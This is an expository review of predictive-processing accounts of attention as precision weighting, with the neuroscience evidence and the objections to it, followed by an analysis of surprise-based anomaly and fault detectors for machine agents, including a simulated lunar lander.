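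If the brain's belief about some quantity and the noise in the signal are both Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision exactly. Let the belief have mean $\mu$ and precision $\Pi_\mu$, and let the senses report a value $s$ with precision $\Pi_s$. The new mean is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{\Pi_s}{\Pi_s + \Pi_\mu}\,(s - \mu)$$

Suppose the error $s - \mu$ is 2 and the belief has a variance of 1. If the signal's expected variance is also 1, the belief moves by 1/2 of the error, or 1. If the expected variance is 16, the belief moves by only 1/17 of the error, or about 0.12, and the weighted square of the error, $\Pi_s(s-\mu)^2$, falls from 4 to 0.25. The error is the same in both cases, but in the second the brain mostly treats it as noise. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* compares this weighting to the Kalman gain, which engineers use to combine predictions with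 noisy measurements.

In the full hierarchy, the weighted error at level $i$ is

$$\xi^{(i)} = \Pi^{(i)}\big(\mu^{(i)} - f(\mu^{(i+1)})\big)$$

where $\mu^{(i)}$ is the estimate at that level and $f(\mu^{(i+1)})$ is the prediction from the level above. Researchers usually suppose that the brain implements the weight $\Pi^{(i)}$ as gain, the sensitivity of the neurons that report errors.

In *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy* (2010), Feldman and Friston proposed that attention consists of inferring these precisions, an idea the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark have defended. On this view, attending to something means giving its errors more weight. Hohwy adds that the weights must sum to one, so increasing one reduces others, which is why attention is selective.

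The theory also covers attention that people don't choose. A sudden bang causes a large error. People have learned that noise usually changes slowly and slightly, so an abrupt change is probably a reliable signal. The brain therefore gives the error a high weight, and the person notices the bang. Static on a television also produces large errors, but a viewer who expects them to be noise gives them little weight. Surprise therefore attracts attention only when the brain expects the surprising signal to be reliable.

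### Why surprise alone can't direct attention

In a simpler theory, attention goes wherever surprise is greatest. Itti and Baldi's model of gaze comes close to this, using Bayesian surprise to predict which part of a scene people will attend to. In *Attention in the predictive mind*, Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017) consider the model accurate in many cases where something outside the person draws attention to a place. They argue that it can't explain how people shift their attention from one thing to another as their task requires, because it applies the same rule to everything in view.

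Their example is an experiment that Neisser and Becklen published in 1975. The experiment used half-silvered mirrors to show people two films in the same part of their visual field, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. People could easily follow either game and ignore the other, and they could switch between them, but they were bad at following both at once. Someone who is following the clapping game has no predictions about the ball game, so the ball game should produce a steady stream of errors. If errors alone directed attention, the ball game would presumably keep interrupting. Precision weighting allows the brain to give those errors little weight while the person follows the clapping game.

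### The Posner cueing task

The theory's standard example is a task that the psychologist Michael Posner introduced in 1980. A person looks at the centre of a screen, where an arrow points left or right. A target then appears, usually on the side the arrow indicated, and the person presses a button as soon as they see it. People respond faster when the target appears on that side, even though they keep their eyes on the centre.

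According to predictive processing, people learn over many trials that the arrow indicates where useful signals will come from. When an arrow points right, the brain gives more weight to errors from the right side of the screen before anything appears there. A target on that side then causes a heavily weighted error, which quickly overturns the belief that the space is empty. A target on the left causes an error with less weight, so the evidence builds up more slowly and the person responds later. Because the error persists, higher levels of the brain eventually revise both the estimate of the target's location and the weights on the two sides. Feldman and Friston simulated this process, and the simulated behaviour and electrical brain activity resembled those of people.

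Faster responses don't by themselves show that gain has changed, because the arrow also makes one location more probable. If the target appears on the indicated side 80% of the time, its surprisal is 0.3 bits there and 2.3 bits on the other side. A brain that adjusted its predictions but weighted all errors equally could also respond faster to the more probable target. The timing of brain responses is more informative, because targets on the side the arrow didn't indicate produce slightly weaker early responses and stronger late ones. If responses simply grew with surprise, the early ones should be stronger too. Low gain followed by a correction would produce the observed pattern.

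### Looking for changes in gain

Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, looked for these changes with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Fourteen people did a version of Posner's task in which the arrow was right in 66% of trials, wrong in 17%, and pointed both ways in the rest. Responses to targets on the left averaged 333 milliseconds when the arrow was right and 355 when it was wrong, compared with 334 and 354 for targets on the right.

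Brown and Friston then fitted a simulated network of eight brain areas to the recordings. They compared eight versions of the network, in which a wrong arrow could change the gain in visual areas, the gain in the parietal cortex (a higher area that helps direct attention), higher areas' control of gain, or any combination of these. In the best version, a wrong arrow changed the gain in visual areas and higher areas' control of it. They were more than 80% confident that parietal gain didn't also need to change. In this version, gain differed between the two sides before the target appeared. When the target appeared on the side the arrow hadn't pointed to, gain for that side began to rise sharply after about 120 milliseconds and peaked just before 200, much as the theory predicts.

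The evidence is weaker than this close match suggests. A preliminary test favoured changes in gain control over changes in ordinary signals from higher areas, but the main comparison covered only different kinds of gain change. Brown and Friston acknowledge that other models could probably explain the recordings as well or better. The effects were also much weaker for targets on the right, where Brown and Friston could not get the model to fit, so the result applies only to targets on the left. The analysis averaged all fourteen people's recordings, so it can't show how many of them had the pattern.

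### Does attention strengthen prediction errors?

In *Attention promotes the neural encoding of prediction errors*, Smout, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether attention strengthens the brain's information about how a surprising stimulus differed from the prediction. Attention should have this effect if it increases the gain on errors. Rival theories hold that attention instead strengthens information about the stimulus itself.

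Twenty-four people watched a stream of striped patterns while electrodes recorded electrical activity from their scalps (EEG). The stripes kept the same angle for 4 to 11 presentations and then changed, so the new angle was surprising. In control blocks, the angle changed every time, so people couldn't predict it. In one session, they watched for rare patterns with finer stripes. In another, they ignored the stripes and watched for a dot in the centre to fade. Participants detected about 76% of the targets in the first task and 73% in the second, so the tasks were similarly difficult.

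Smout's team used the recordings to estimate the angle of each pattern and the difference between that angle and the previous one. Attention strengthened information about the angle itself, but surprising patterns produced no more of this information than controls did. As the gain theory predicts, attention strengthened information about the difference for surprising patterns but not for controls. This effect appeared between 332 and 480 milliseconds after the pattern. The result is good evidence that attention and error interact. However, people who ignored the stripes may also have predicted them less firmly, which would have made their errors smaller before the brain applied any weight.

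Dercksen, Widmann and Wetzel (2026), in *Voluntary Attention Selectively Modulates Omission Responses*, tried to hold predictions constant. Their 33 participants watched a video of clapping hands in which the clap was unexpectedly silent 12.5% of the time. Because the ear receives nothing during the silence, any response to it must come from the brain's prediction. To remove responses to the video, Dercksen's team subtracted the responses recorded in blocks where the hands never made a sound. Participants either listened for an occasional reversed clap or watched for a change in the colour of a cross.

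The brain responded to the missing sound about 104, 136 and 168 milliseconds after it should have begun, whichever task the person was doing. For these early responses, the data favoured no effect of attention by odds of about 4 to 1 up to 6 to 1. Later responses, at 338 and 432 milliseconds, appeared only when people were listening, not when they were watching the cross. Dercksen's team describe this late effect as strong, but the data favoured it by only 1.7 to 1 at 338 milliseconds and 3.8 to 1 at 432. A response at 370 milliseconds showed no clear effect.

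If the early responses are sensory prediction errors, the simplest version of the theory predicts that attention should have enlarged them. Dercksen and colleagues suggest that attention might make errors more specific instead of larger, or that participants tuned their hearing to the reversed clap rather than the normal one. Participants also rated their attention to the sounds while watching the cross at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Still, attention changed only the responses after about 330 milliseconds, which suggests that it may affect what the brain does with an error more than how it first detects a mismatch. Smout's results are less clear. Attention's effect on information about the difference in angle also began at about 330 milliseconds, but attention increased the extra brain response to surprising patterns from about 176 milliseconds. Dercksen's result is also hard to reconcile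 with Brown and Friston's model, in which gain changes in visual areas before the target arrives, although hearing and vision may differ.

### What the recordings can't distinguish

Although Clark co-authored it, the review by Walsh and colleagues is cautious about the evidence for predictive processing in general. For example, the theory predicts that neurons will respond less to a repeated stimulus, and they do, but neurons that became less responsive with use would show the same decline. A better test is whether the decline depends on expectation. Summerfield and colleagues found that it did in a brain area that responds to faces, where expected repetitions produced smaller responses than unexpected ones.

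Responses to missing stimuli seem more direct evidence, since traditional models without predictions can't easily explain them. But if an error neuron simply subtracted the prediction from the input, it would have to fire at a negative rate when the input was missing, which is impossible. Some researchers therefore think these responses come mostly from the neurons that carry predictions. If they are right, the early responses in Dercksen's study might not be errors, and attention's lack of effect on them would be less of a problem for the theory.

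Scalp recordings can't easily settle the matter, because they combine the activity of a huge number of neurons. The theory often predicts opposite changes in prediction neurons and error neurons, so it's unclear what their combined signal should look like.

### Strong responses to expected targets

If accurate predictions cancel errors, an expected stimulus should produce only a small brain response. Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2013) object in *Attention is more than prediction precision* that stimuli people are looking for can produce large responses even when they appear often and are therefore predictable.

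Defenders reply that attention increases the weight, or precision, given to the remaining error. An error of 0.5 with a precision of 16 gives a weighted error of 8, whereas an error of 2 with a precision of 1 gives 2. A well-predicted target can therefore produce a larger response than a surprising distraction. This explanation requires some error to remain, because an error of zero stays zero at any weight. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a suitable choice of precision could explain almost any size of response. To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate the expected precision independently of the response they want to explain.

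Bowman's team also object that people can find things without knowing beforehand where they are. Someone asked to find the nearest word in bold will soon look at a heading. Looking there makes the signal more precise, but this precision seems to result from attention rather than cause it. Clark answered that when someone searches for a four-leaf clover, the brain can increase the gain on errors associated with the clover's shape throughout the visual field. A provisional detection then guides the eyes to the right place.

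Ransom and Fazelpour's *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention* objects that this would guide the eyes to the wrong things. If the brain predicts a four-leaf clover, everything that isn't one should cause a larger error than the clover does. Hohwy replied in a published comment that increasing the weight on errors about the clover's features reduces the weight on errors about other features, so the other plants attract less attention. In their later chapter, Ransom and Fazelpour accept that this resembles a successful model of visual search, in which looking for a feature increases activity in the neurons that detect it. But those neurons signal where the feature is present, and the theory still has to explain how neurons that signal only errors could have the same effect.

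### Attending at will

People can also decide to look at a blank office wall for no particular reason. Hohwy explains this by treating the decision like Posner's arrow. People have learned that they usually get precise signals from places they choose to attend to, so the decision raises the expected precision of signals from the wall, which raises their gain.

Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole object that attending to anything else a person might choose to look at, such as a piece of lint on a sweater, would also make its signals more precise. Since the expectation is the same for both, it can't explain why someone looks at the wall and not the lint. They conclude that the desire to look at the wall directs attention, and that the increase in precision follows.

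In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, Clark (2017) replied that the objection treats desires as unexplained and separate from beliefs. In predictive processing, a desire is a prediction. Someone who wants to be at the window falsely predicts that they are already there, then removes the error by walking over. Likewise, whatever we would normally say causes a desire to attend to the wall instead causes a belief that raises the expected precision of signals from it. Clark argues that if rival theories can't explain where such desires come from either, this gap isn't a special weakness of predictive processing.

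Ransom and Fazelpour answered that shifting attention differs from walking to a window. A person can keep their eyes on a page while shifting their attention to a lamp at the edge of their vision. They don't move, so there is no error about their body's position to remove, and they could already see the lamp. Ransom and Fazelpour also argued that almost any explanation can be restated in terms of beliefs and precision after the fact, so the theory needs to make new predictions.

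This last point seems the stronger one. Clark's reply shows that the theory can accommodate voluntary attention, but it doesn't help predict when a person will choose the wall over the lint. Slagter and van Moorselaar (2021), in *Attention and distraction in the predictive brain*, make a more testable case for distraction. In an experiment by Wang and Theeuwes, people could suppress an eye-catching distractor in displays of four items but not in displays of six or ten. Wang and Theeuwes thought this was because the distractor stood out more in the larger displays. Slagter and van Moorselaar point out that the larger displays had 900 or 56,700 possible arrangements, compared with 72 for the four-item displays, so people had less opportunity to learn that the distractor was uninformative. They predict that with enough practice it would stop attracting attention in the larger displays too. This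 would test whether people learn precision, but it concerns involuntary attention and doesn't explain why a person chooses the wall.

### The dog that is usually absent

People also watch for things that matter to them even when those things are unlikely. Ransom and colleagues describe someone who walks past the same house every day. One day a Doberman rushes at the fence, barking, and from then on the walker checks the yard each time, although the dog is seldom there. They argue that precision can't explain this, because the walker doesn't expect a reliable signal from the yard. The walker looks because being startled is unpleasant. Experiments show that things people associate with reward or punishment can attract attention even when they don't stand out and are irrelevant to the task.

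In reply to an earlier version of the example, in which the dog is out one day in twenty, Hohwy argues that the walker's uncertainty matters. If the walker knew that the dog came out exactly every twentieth day, he would have no reason to check on the other nineteen, but if its appearances are unpredictable, it makes sense to keep watching. Hohwy adds that people learn how harmful it is to assume wrongly that a dangerous dog is absent.

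Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a harmless cat appears in another yard on the same unpredictable schedule. The probabilities and the uncertainty are identical, but few people would watch for the cat as carefully as for the dog. The difference comes from how bad it is to be caught unprepared, which is the second part of Hohwy's reply. Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, treats the loss from an outcome separately from its probability. If being startled is 100 times as bad as the effort of a glance, and the dog is there 5% of the time, the expected loss from not looking is 5 times the effort of a glance, so it's worth looking. If missing the cat is only twice as bad as that effort, the expected loss is 0.1 times the effort, so it isn't worth looking.

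Friston's version of predictive processing tries to do without a separate measure of how good or bad an outcome is. It equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so an animal that wants to avoid being bitten in effect expects not to be bitten. An "expected" outcome is then partly one that the animal prefers, so surprise no longer measures only how improbable an event is.

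Ransom and colleagues examine three further attempts to explain emotional attention within the theory, including one based on predictions about the body's internal state and one based on how quickly free energy changes. They reject all three and conclude that minimizing prediction error isn't enough to explain everything the mind does. This seems to be the most serious objection, because neither the size of an error nor its precision indicates how harmful a mistake would be. A machine detector that weighted its errors by precision alone would have the same limitation.

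## Would weighting surprise by expected noise fix the machine detectors?

Precision weighting might still solve a more basic problem, which is that machine detectors can raise alarms at harmless randomness such as television static. A detector that thresholds raw surprisal flags every frame of static, whereas one that measures surprise relative to the noise expected on that channel raises no alarm.

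### Excess surprise

Suppose a model predicts that a reading $y$ will be near $\mu$, with Gaussian noise of precision $\Pi$. The surprisal in nats is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\Pi(y-\mu)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\Pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The first term is half the precision-weighted squared error. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) derives the same weighted error from the probability of an image under a standard predictive-coding model. The second term is half the logarithm of the variance, so surprisal rises with the expected noise even when the prediction is good.

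The squared error averages $1/\Pi$, so the first term averages 1/2. Putting 1/2 in its place gives the expected surprisal, which is the entropy $H$. Subtracting $H$ from $S$ leaves what one might call excess surprise:

$$S - H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Pi(y-\mu)^2 - 1\big]$$

Each of the 3,072 values in a camera image might vary with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels when the camera faces a blank wall, and 50 when it faces a screen full of static. The average surprisal is then about 6,500 nats for the wall and 16,400 for the static, so a threshold that suits the wall flags every frame of static. Excess surprise averages zero in both cases, with a standard deviation of 39 nats, so one threshold works for both.

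Excess surprise resembles the typicality test, which also compares surprisal with an average. The typicality test uses one average for all the training data, while excess surprise uses the average for the current situation. Suppose the camera spends half its time on the wall and half on the static. The overall average is about 11,400 nats, so the typicality test has to accept anything within about 5,000 nats of that. If the static froze into a uniform grey, its surprisal would fall to about 14,800 nats. The test would accept this, even though the excess surprise would be −1,536 nats, 39 standard deviations below normal. This comparison comes from the formulas, not an experiment, and assumes that the model predicts each situation separately. For a model of whole images without context, excess surprise is the same as the typicality score and has the same mixed record on photographs.

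Wang and colleagues discuss a similar correction called Residual Information Surprise, which subtracts the surprisal of the most probable outcome instead of the average. It is correctly zero for every throw at the evenly covered dartboard. But it is also zero for 100 heads in a row from the coin that lands heads 75% of the time, because that is the most probable sequence. Its excess surprise is about −40 bits, so a two-sided alarm would catch it. Wang and colleagues object that residual surprise requires the true probability of the most probable outcome, which real systems rarely have. The same objection applies to excess surprise, because the expected noise is also an estimate.

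### A noisier sensor or a changed world

The estimate of expected noise comes from training data, so it can be wrong in the situations where the alarm matters. If a sensor's noise triples, its squared errors become nine times as large on average. With the old precision, the weighted squared error averages 9 instead of 1, and excess surprise averages 4 nats per reading.

An alarm is reasonable at that point, but a change in the world could produce errors of the same size. The agent should rely on its readings less if the sensor is failing, but more if the world has changed, because its old beliefs are then out of date.

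Re-estimating the noise from recent errors can't distinguish larger errors caused by the sensor from those caused by a change in the world. In either case, once the estimated standard deviation has tripled, the weighted error averages 1 again and the alarm stops.

Yu and Dayan analysed this problem for the brain in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005), developing a distinction they had proposed in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (2002). Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a familiar source, such as a weather forecast that is wrong one day in ten. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the situation seems to have changed, for example when El Niño makes the forecasts much less reliable than usual.

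Their model learns a version of Posner's task with arrows of several colours. Only one colour predicts where the target will appear, and the experimenter sometimes changes that colour without warning. When the arrow is wrong, the learner has to decide whether this was an ordinary miss or a sign that a different colour now matters. Let $u_e$ be the estimated chance that the relevant arrow misleads, and $u_u$ the learner's doubt that it is still the relevant one. The learner should conclude that the context has changed if

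$$u_u > \frac{u_e}{0.5 + u_e}$$

This is equivalent to $0.5\,u_u > u_e(1-u_u)$. The left side is the chance that the arrow has become irrelevant and was wrong by chance, since an irrelevant arrow is wrong half the time. The right side is the chance that it is still relevant but misled. If the arrow normally misleads 1% of the time, the learner needs 2% doubt about its relevance to conclude that the context has changed, compared with 37.5% if it misleads 30% of the time.

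Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with norepinephrine. When they halved the simulated norepinephrine, the learner was slow to detect one change of colour and never detected the next. Its estimate of ordinary unreliability gradually rose to account for the misses. When they halved acetylcholine instead, the learner often mistook ordinary misses for changes. Halving both did less damage than halving either one alone, because the errors partly cancelled out.

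### How noise and change differ over time

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, built a model that estimates both quantities from the observations alone. Its starting point is the Kalman filter. A hidden value drifts at random, with variance $v$ per step, and each reading adds noise with variance $s$. The belief moves by the same share of each prediction error as in precision weighting, except that drift adds to the belief's variance $w$:

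$$\alpha = \frac{w+v}{w+v+s}$$

This share is the learning rate. The table gives the values it settles at when the learner knows $v$ and $s$, calculated for the settings that Piray and Daw simulated.

| | Little noise ($s=1$) | Much noise ($s=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow change ($v=0.5$)** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **Fast change ($v=1.5$)** | 0.69 | 0.50 |

More change calls for faster learning and more noise for slower learning, although both make the readings more surprising.

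A single reading can't show whether noise or a real change caused an error, but a sequence of readings can. The next reading tends to fall back after a jump due to noise and to stay near the new value after a real change. Piray and Daw measure this by autocorrelation, the correlation between successive readings, which real change raises and noise lowers. In their model, where $v$ is the variance of the real change between readings and $s$ is the variance of the noise, the difference between two successive readings has variance $v+2s$, and neighbouring differences have covariance $-s$. With $v=0.5$ and $s=1$, the variance is 2.5 and the correlation between neighbouring differences is −0.4. With $v=2.3$ and $s=0.1$, the variance is again 2.5, but the correlation is only −0.04. An alarm based only on the size of the jumps can't distinguish these two cases. An alarm that also measures the correlation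 between neighbouring jumps can, but it needs more readings. Running totals of normalised error use the same kind of evidence.

Piray and Daw then removed one half of the model at a time. Without the half that tracks noise, the model attributed noise to change and learned faster when it should have learned more slowly. Without the half that tracks change, it made the opposite mistake. Machine detectors can fail in the same two ways. One with a fixed noise estimate may mistake a worn sensor for a change in the environment, and one that adjusts its noise estimate too readily may miss a real change because it attributes the surprise to noise.

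Animal experiments illustrate how steady noise makes change harder to detect. In one experiment, rats learned that a moderate shock followed a tone, but the shock was omitted on a few trials near the end of training. When the shock was later made stronger, these rats learned faster than rats that had been shocked after every tone. By contrast, animals rewarded on only half of the trials throughout training take longer to stop responding once the rewards end than animals rewarded on every trial. An agent that works with an unreliable tool would probably also be slow to detect that the tool had stopped working altogether.

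People don't always separate noise from change well either. Piray and Daw cite experiments in which people correctly learned more slowly when outcomes were noisier. But in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), people adjusted their learning to the rate of change and showed no overall adjustment to noise. When the environment was changing slowly, more noise even made them learn faster, as the model without a representation of noise predicts.

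### When weighting silences the alarm

Precision weighting can also hide events that a person should see. In simulations reported in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, an agent looked less often at places where it expected imprecise signals. This is an efficient way to gather information, but an agent that behaved this way would attend least to its worst sensors.

Robust predictive coding, which Rao proposed in 1998, goes further by treating very large errors as outliers. As Jiang and Rao describe it, the squared error $e_i^2$ at each point of an image receives the weight

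$$w_i = \min\left\{1, \frac{c}{e_i^2}\right\}$$

where $c$ is a threshold. If $c$ is 9, a squared error of 4 counts in full, while a squared error of 100 counts as only 9. In a stricter version, errors above the threshold count as zero. A network that used this method could recognize a toy duck behind another object by filtering out the pixels that didn't fit. This is useful for recognizing ducks, but if a person steps between a robot and the box it is tracking, the person is the outlier. A developer could keep a record of the filtered pixels and use it as an alarm, but the filter doesn't do this by itself.

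*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents with several sensors. The agents use DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy. At each step, the model predicts a compact description of the next state, then revises it using the sensor readings. The size of the revision is the agent's Bayesian surprise.

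The procedure first calculates the surprise that each sensor would cause on its own. It then switches the sensors off one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and the agent acts on the combination that produced the least surprise. During training, the team masked random sensors so that a missing one would not itself cause surprise.

Tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, covered stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. Random noise, glare, jitter or delay corrupted up to five sensors. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's scores fell steeply, often to near zero or below, while the agent that discarded surprising sensors lost much less. Delay lowered every agent's score. In Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without hitting obstacles, discarding surprising sensors was the most robust method tested and kept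 a competitive balance between task score and safety violations.

At least one sensor was always intact in these tests, which leaves open the harder case in which an event in the world causes the surprise. If a pedestrian steps into the road and one camera fails to detect them, that camera may well be the least surprising sensor. A rule that minimizes surprise could then discard the sensors that did detect the pedestrian.

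Zollicoffer's team also studied agents with one sensor. These agents reject an image if the model's error in reconstructing it is more than five standard deviations above normal, and act on the model's prediction instead. On the four-lane road, they scored higher than the ordinary agent, a median filter and another noise-resistant world model.

The team also compared two other ways to decide which images to reject: Bayesian surprise and a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise. The table gives average driving scores when 75% of the images were corrupted.

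| Corruption | Trained classifier | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Occlusion | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringing | −188 | 106 |
| Jitter | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The scores varied widely between runs, but the pattern supports the case for surprise. The classifier did better than surprise on occlusion and on the noise it had trained on, and it failed badly on the other three corruptions. Surprise never did very well, but it worked to some degree on all five without any training examples of corruption.

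Still, an agent that discards a reading instead of escalating it carries on with less information, and nobody learns that anything unusual has happened. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a rejected reading could lead to a cautious response such as pulling over, but their experiments measured how well the agent continued its task. In a brief test in the game Crafter, they made some cows attack like zombies, and agents that ignored surprising views of the game tended to score better. A supervisor would also want to know that the cows had become dangerous. The same surprise score could serve both purposes if the agent notified a person whenever it rejected a reading.

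### Is the agent still learning?

Wang and colleagues take a different approach to randomness. Their Mutual Information Surprise measures whether new data strengthen or weaken the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the output $y$ that comes from knowing the input $x$:

$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

They estimate it from the first $n$ observations, estimate it again after $m$ more, and take the difference:

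$$\mathrm{MIS} = \hat{I}_{n+m} - \hat{I}_n$$

The detector raises an alarm if the difference falls outside a range calculated from $n$, $m$ and the accepted error rate. Pure noise adds nothing to mutual information, no matter how improbable each frame is.

They compared this measure with Shannon and Bayesian surprise in six simulations of a system whose output was the last digit of a number. Each simulation began with 100 observations of numbers up to 30. When the system then sampled larger numbers in the ordinary way, MIS stayed in its range, but the other two measures fluctuated erratically. MIS fell below the range when the system sampled the number 7 a hundred times and when random digits replaced the outputs. It rose above the range when every new number was far from all earlier ones, when noise disappeared from the outputs, and when new kinds of output appeared.

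The repeated 7 is the most useful result for an alarm because it shows that MIS would detect the loss of variety when a server gets stuck on one message. A conventional alarm would stay silent, since surprisal falls when a familiar event repeats.

Wang's team also used MIS to control simulated sensors that mapped changing pollution. MIS reduced the average error of four sampling strategies by 24% to 76%. A conventional rule, which discarded old data whenever accumulated surprisal passed a threshold, was triggered so constantly that too little data remained. With this rule, the strategies' error was between 3 and 37 times as high as without it.

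These results are encouraging, but Wang and colleagues designed the simulations around the kinds of change that MIS is meant to detect. The measure also can't respond to a single event. One fraudulent invoice, for example, would change the estimate far too little to trigger an alarm. With 20 new observations after the first 100, their formula allows the estimate to fall by 0.42 nats or rise by 0.45 before an alarm, compared with a total of 2.3 nats for a perfectly predictable digit.

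Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the outputs mean. If the "archive" and "delete" buttons in an office program swapped functions, each click would still predict its result perfectly, so the true mutual information would stay the same. An estimate that pooled clicks from before and after the swap would fall, but only gradually, and the agent might delete many files in the meantime.

### Reliability and stakes

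Even a perfect estimate of the noise would leave out the cost of a mistake. Suppose a check costs $5 and the reviewer corrects 80% of the mistakes they see. If a mistake would lose $100, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds 6.25%. If it would lose $100,000, the threshold is 0.00625%. So two payments with the same excess surprise can need thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand.

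Precision weighting can also rank two warnings in the wrong order. Suppose an accurate thermometer in an office is five standard deviations from its usual reading, while a worn smoke sensor in a battery store is only two standard deviations above its usual reading. Their excess surprise is 12 and 1.5 nats, so the office ranks first, but someone who can check only one room should probably go to the battery store.

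One reply is to include importance in the weights. Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021) note in their review of robotics research, *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*, that precision weights can depend on how useful a signal is in its context as well as on how reliable it is. They also found that robotics researchers had paid little attention to precision weighting, so there was little practical evidence of how such weights behave.

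A drawback of this proposal is that the same weight also determines how much a reading changes the agent's beliefs. If developers raise the smoke sensor's weight because fires do so much damage, the agent will treat a poor sensor as an accurate one and conclude too readily that there is a fire. It makes more sense to estimate the chance of a fire using the sensor's true precision, then multiply it by the loss a fire would cause. Better noise estimates improve the estimated chance of a fire, but estimating the loss requires knowing what is in the room.

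## Do surprise scores catch faults and changes in the world of a trained control agent?

Surprise scores have some advantages in control tasks that they lack with photographs. A simulated robot may observe only a few dozen numbers, and simple density models do well on data with so few dimensions. A detector can also check whether the world responded as expected to the agent's last action.

A control agent's actions shape its next inputs, and a fault may at first show only in how one state follows from another. By the time the states themselves look unusual, it may be too late to prevent an accident.

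### Predicting the result of each action

The most direct method is to learn the environment's dynamics, the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state, and to score how badly the learned rule predicts what happens. In the version that Mittag and colleagues tested, developers first run the trained agent in normal conditions and record every state, action and next state. They then train several networks on these records. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. In deployment, the detector draws several guesses from each network and keeps the squared distance between the observed state and the closest guess:

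$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $m$ is the network and $k$ the draw.

Suppose a lander is falling at a speed of 0.50 when it fires its main engine. The networks' predictions for its next speed range from 0.36 to 0.40, but a fault has doubled the engine's effect and the speed drops to 0.26. The closest prediction is off by 0.10, so the score, which is the square of that error, is 0.01. If the closest prediction is normally off by 0.01, this is 100 times the usual score. Both 0.50 and 0.26 are ordinary speeds for a lander, so a detector that scored each state separately would not flag either one.

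Keeping only the smallest error has some of the benefit of precision weighting. When the networks predict a lot of noise, their predicted states spread out, so one of them will probably be close to the observed state.

### Nine faults in a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues compared this dynamics detector with seven others in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent must land a small spacecraft. The agent observes eight numbers, such as its height, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 episodes of each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166.

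The dynamics detector had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874. A detector that summarizes the last few steps with statistics such as averages and slopes came second with 0.839, followed by the density of individual states with 0.730 and ensemble disagreement with 0.720. Disagreement may have done worse because it doesn't use the observed next state. If an engine becomes twice as strong, the networks still make the same predictions for familiar states, so their disagreement doesn't change.

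The table shows the detector with the best AUROC for each fault. The fourth column gives the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps. The last column gives the average number of steps before the detector fired at its own threshold, where 334 means it never fired.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
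| Readings shuffled over time | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Recent statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | State density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Larger movements | Dynamics | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck engine | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements that grow gradually | Dynamics | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | Dynamics | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
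| Larger movements after main-engine use only | Dynamics | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Mittag's team added all the sensor faults to recordings of normal flights, so the agent never steered by the bad readings as it would have in a real flight. The almost perfect detection of the first four faults may therefore not carry over to real flights. The other four faults, which affected the engines or the lander's movement, took place during the flight.

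With the engine stuck, the dynamics detector still received the action the agent had commanded, not the one the engine carried out, so it could detect the fault only as a prediction error. State density detected the fault better because the stuck engine soon pushed the lander into unusual states. Density is therefore a useful alarm here, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The last fault should suit a dynamics detector, because the error always follows the same action. Its low AUROC may be partly due to the scoring, which counts every step after step 166 as faulty, even when the lander didn't use its main engine. If the lander used that engine on 27% of the steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.64. The detector also didn't fire in any of the 20 episodes, which is a separate problem with the threshold.

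Detection also depends heavily on the size of the fault. When each movement was 15% larger than normal, the dynamics detector's AUROC was 0.608. It rose to 0.826 when movements were 60% larger and to 0.927 when they were 2.2 times the normal size. All these results come from one environment and one trained agent.

### Scores that rise without a fault

Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault begins can make the detector look accurate only because its scores change over the course of an episode. Suppose the scores in a normal episode are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If someone labels the last two steps as faulty, both "faulty" scores are higher than both normal ones and the AUROC is 1.0, although nothing went wrong. This can easily happen in LunarLander, because the lander is in the air early in an episode and usually on the ground later.

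Mittag's team measured this effect by labelling the later part of normal episodes as faulty. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.812 on these imaginary faults. The dynamics detector and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

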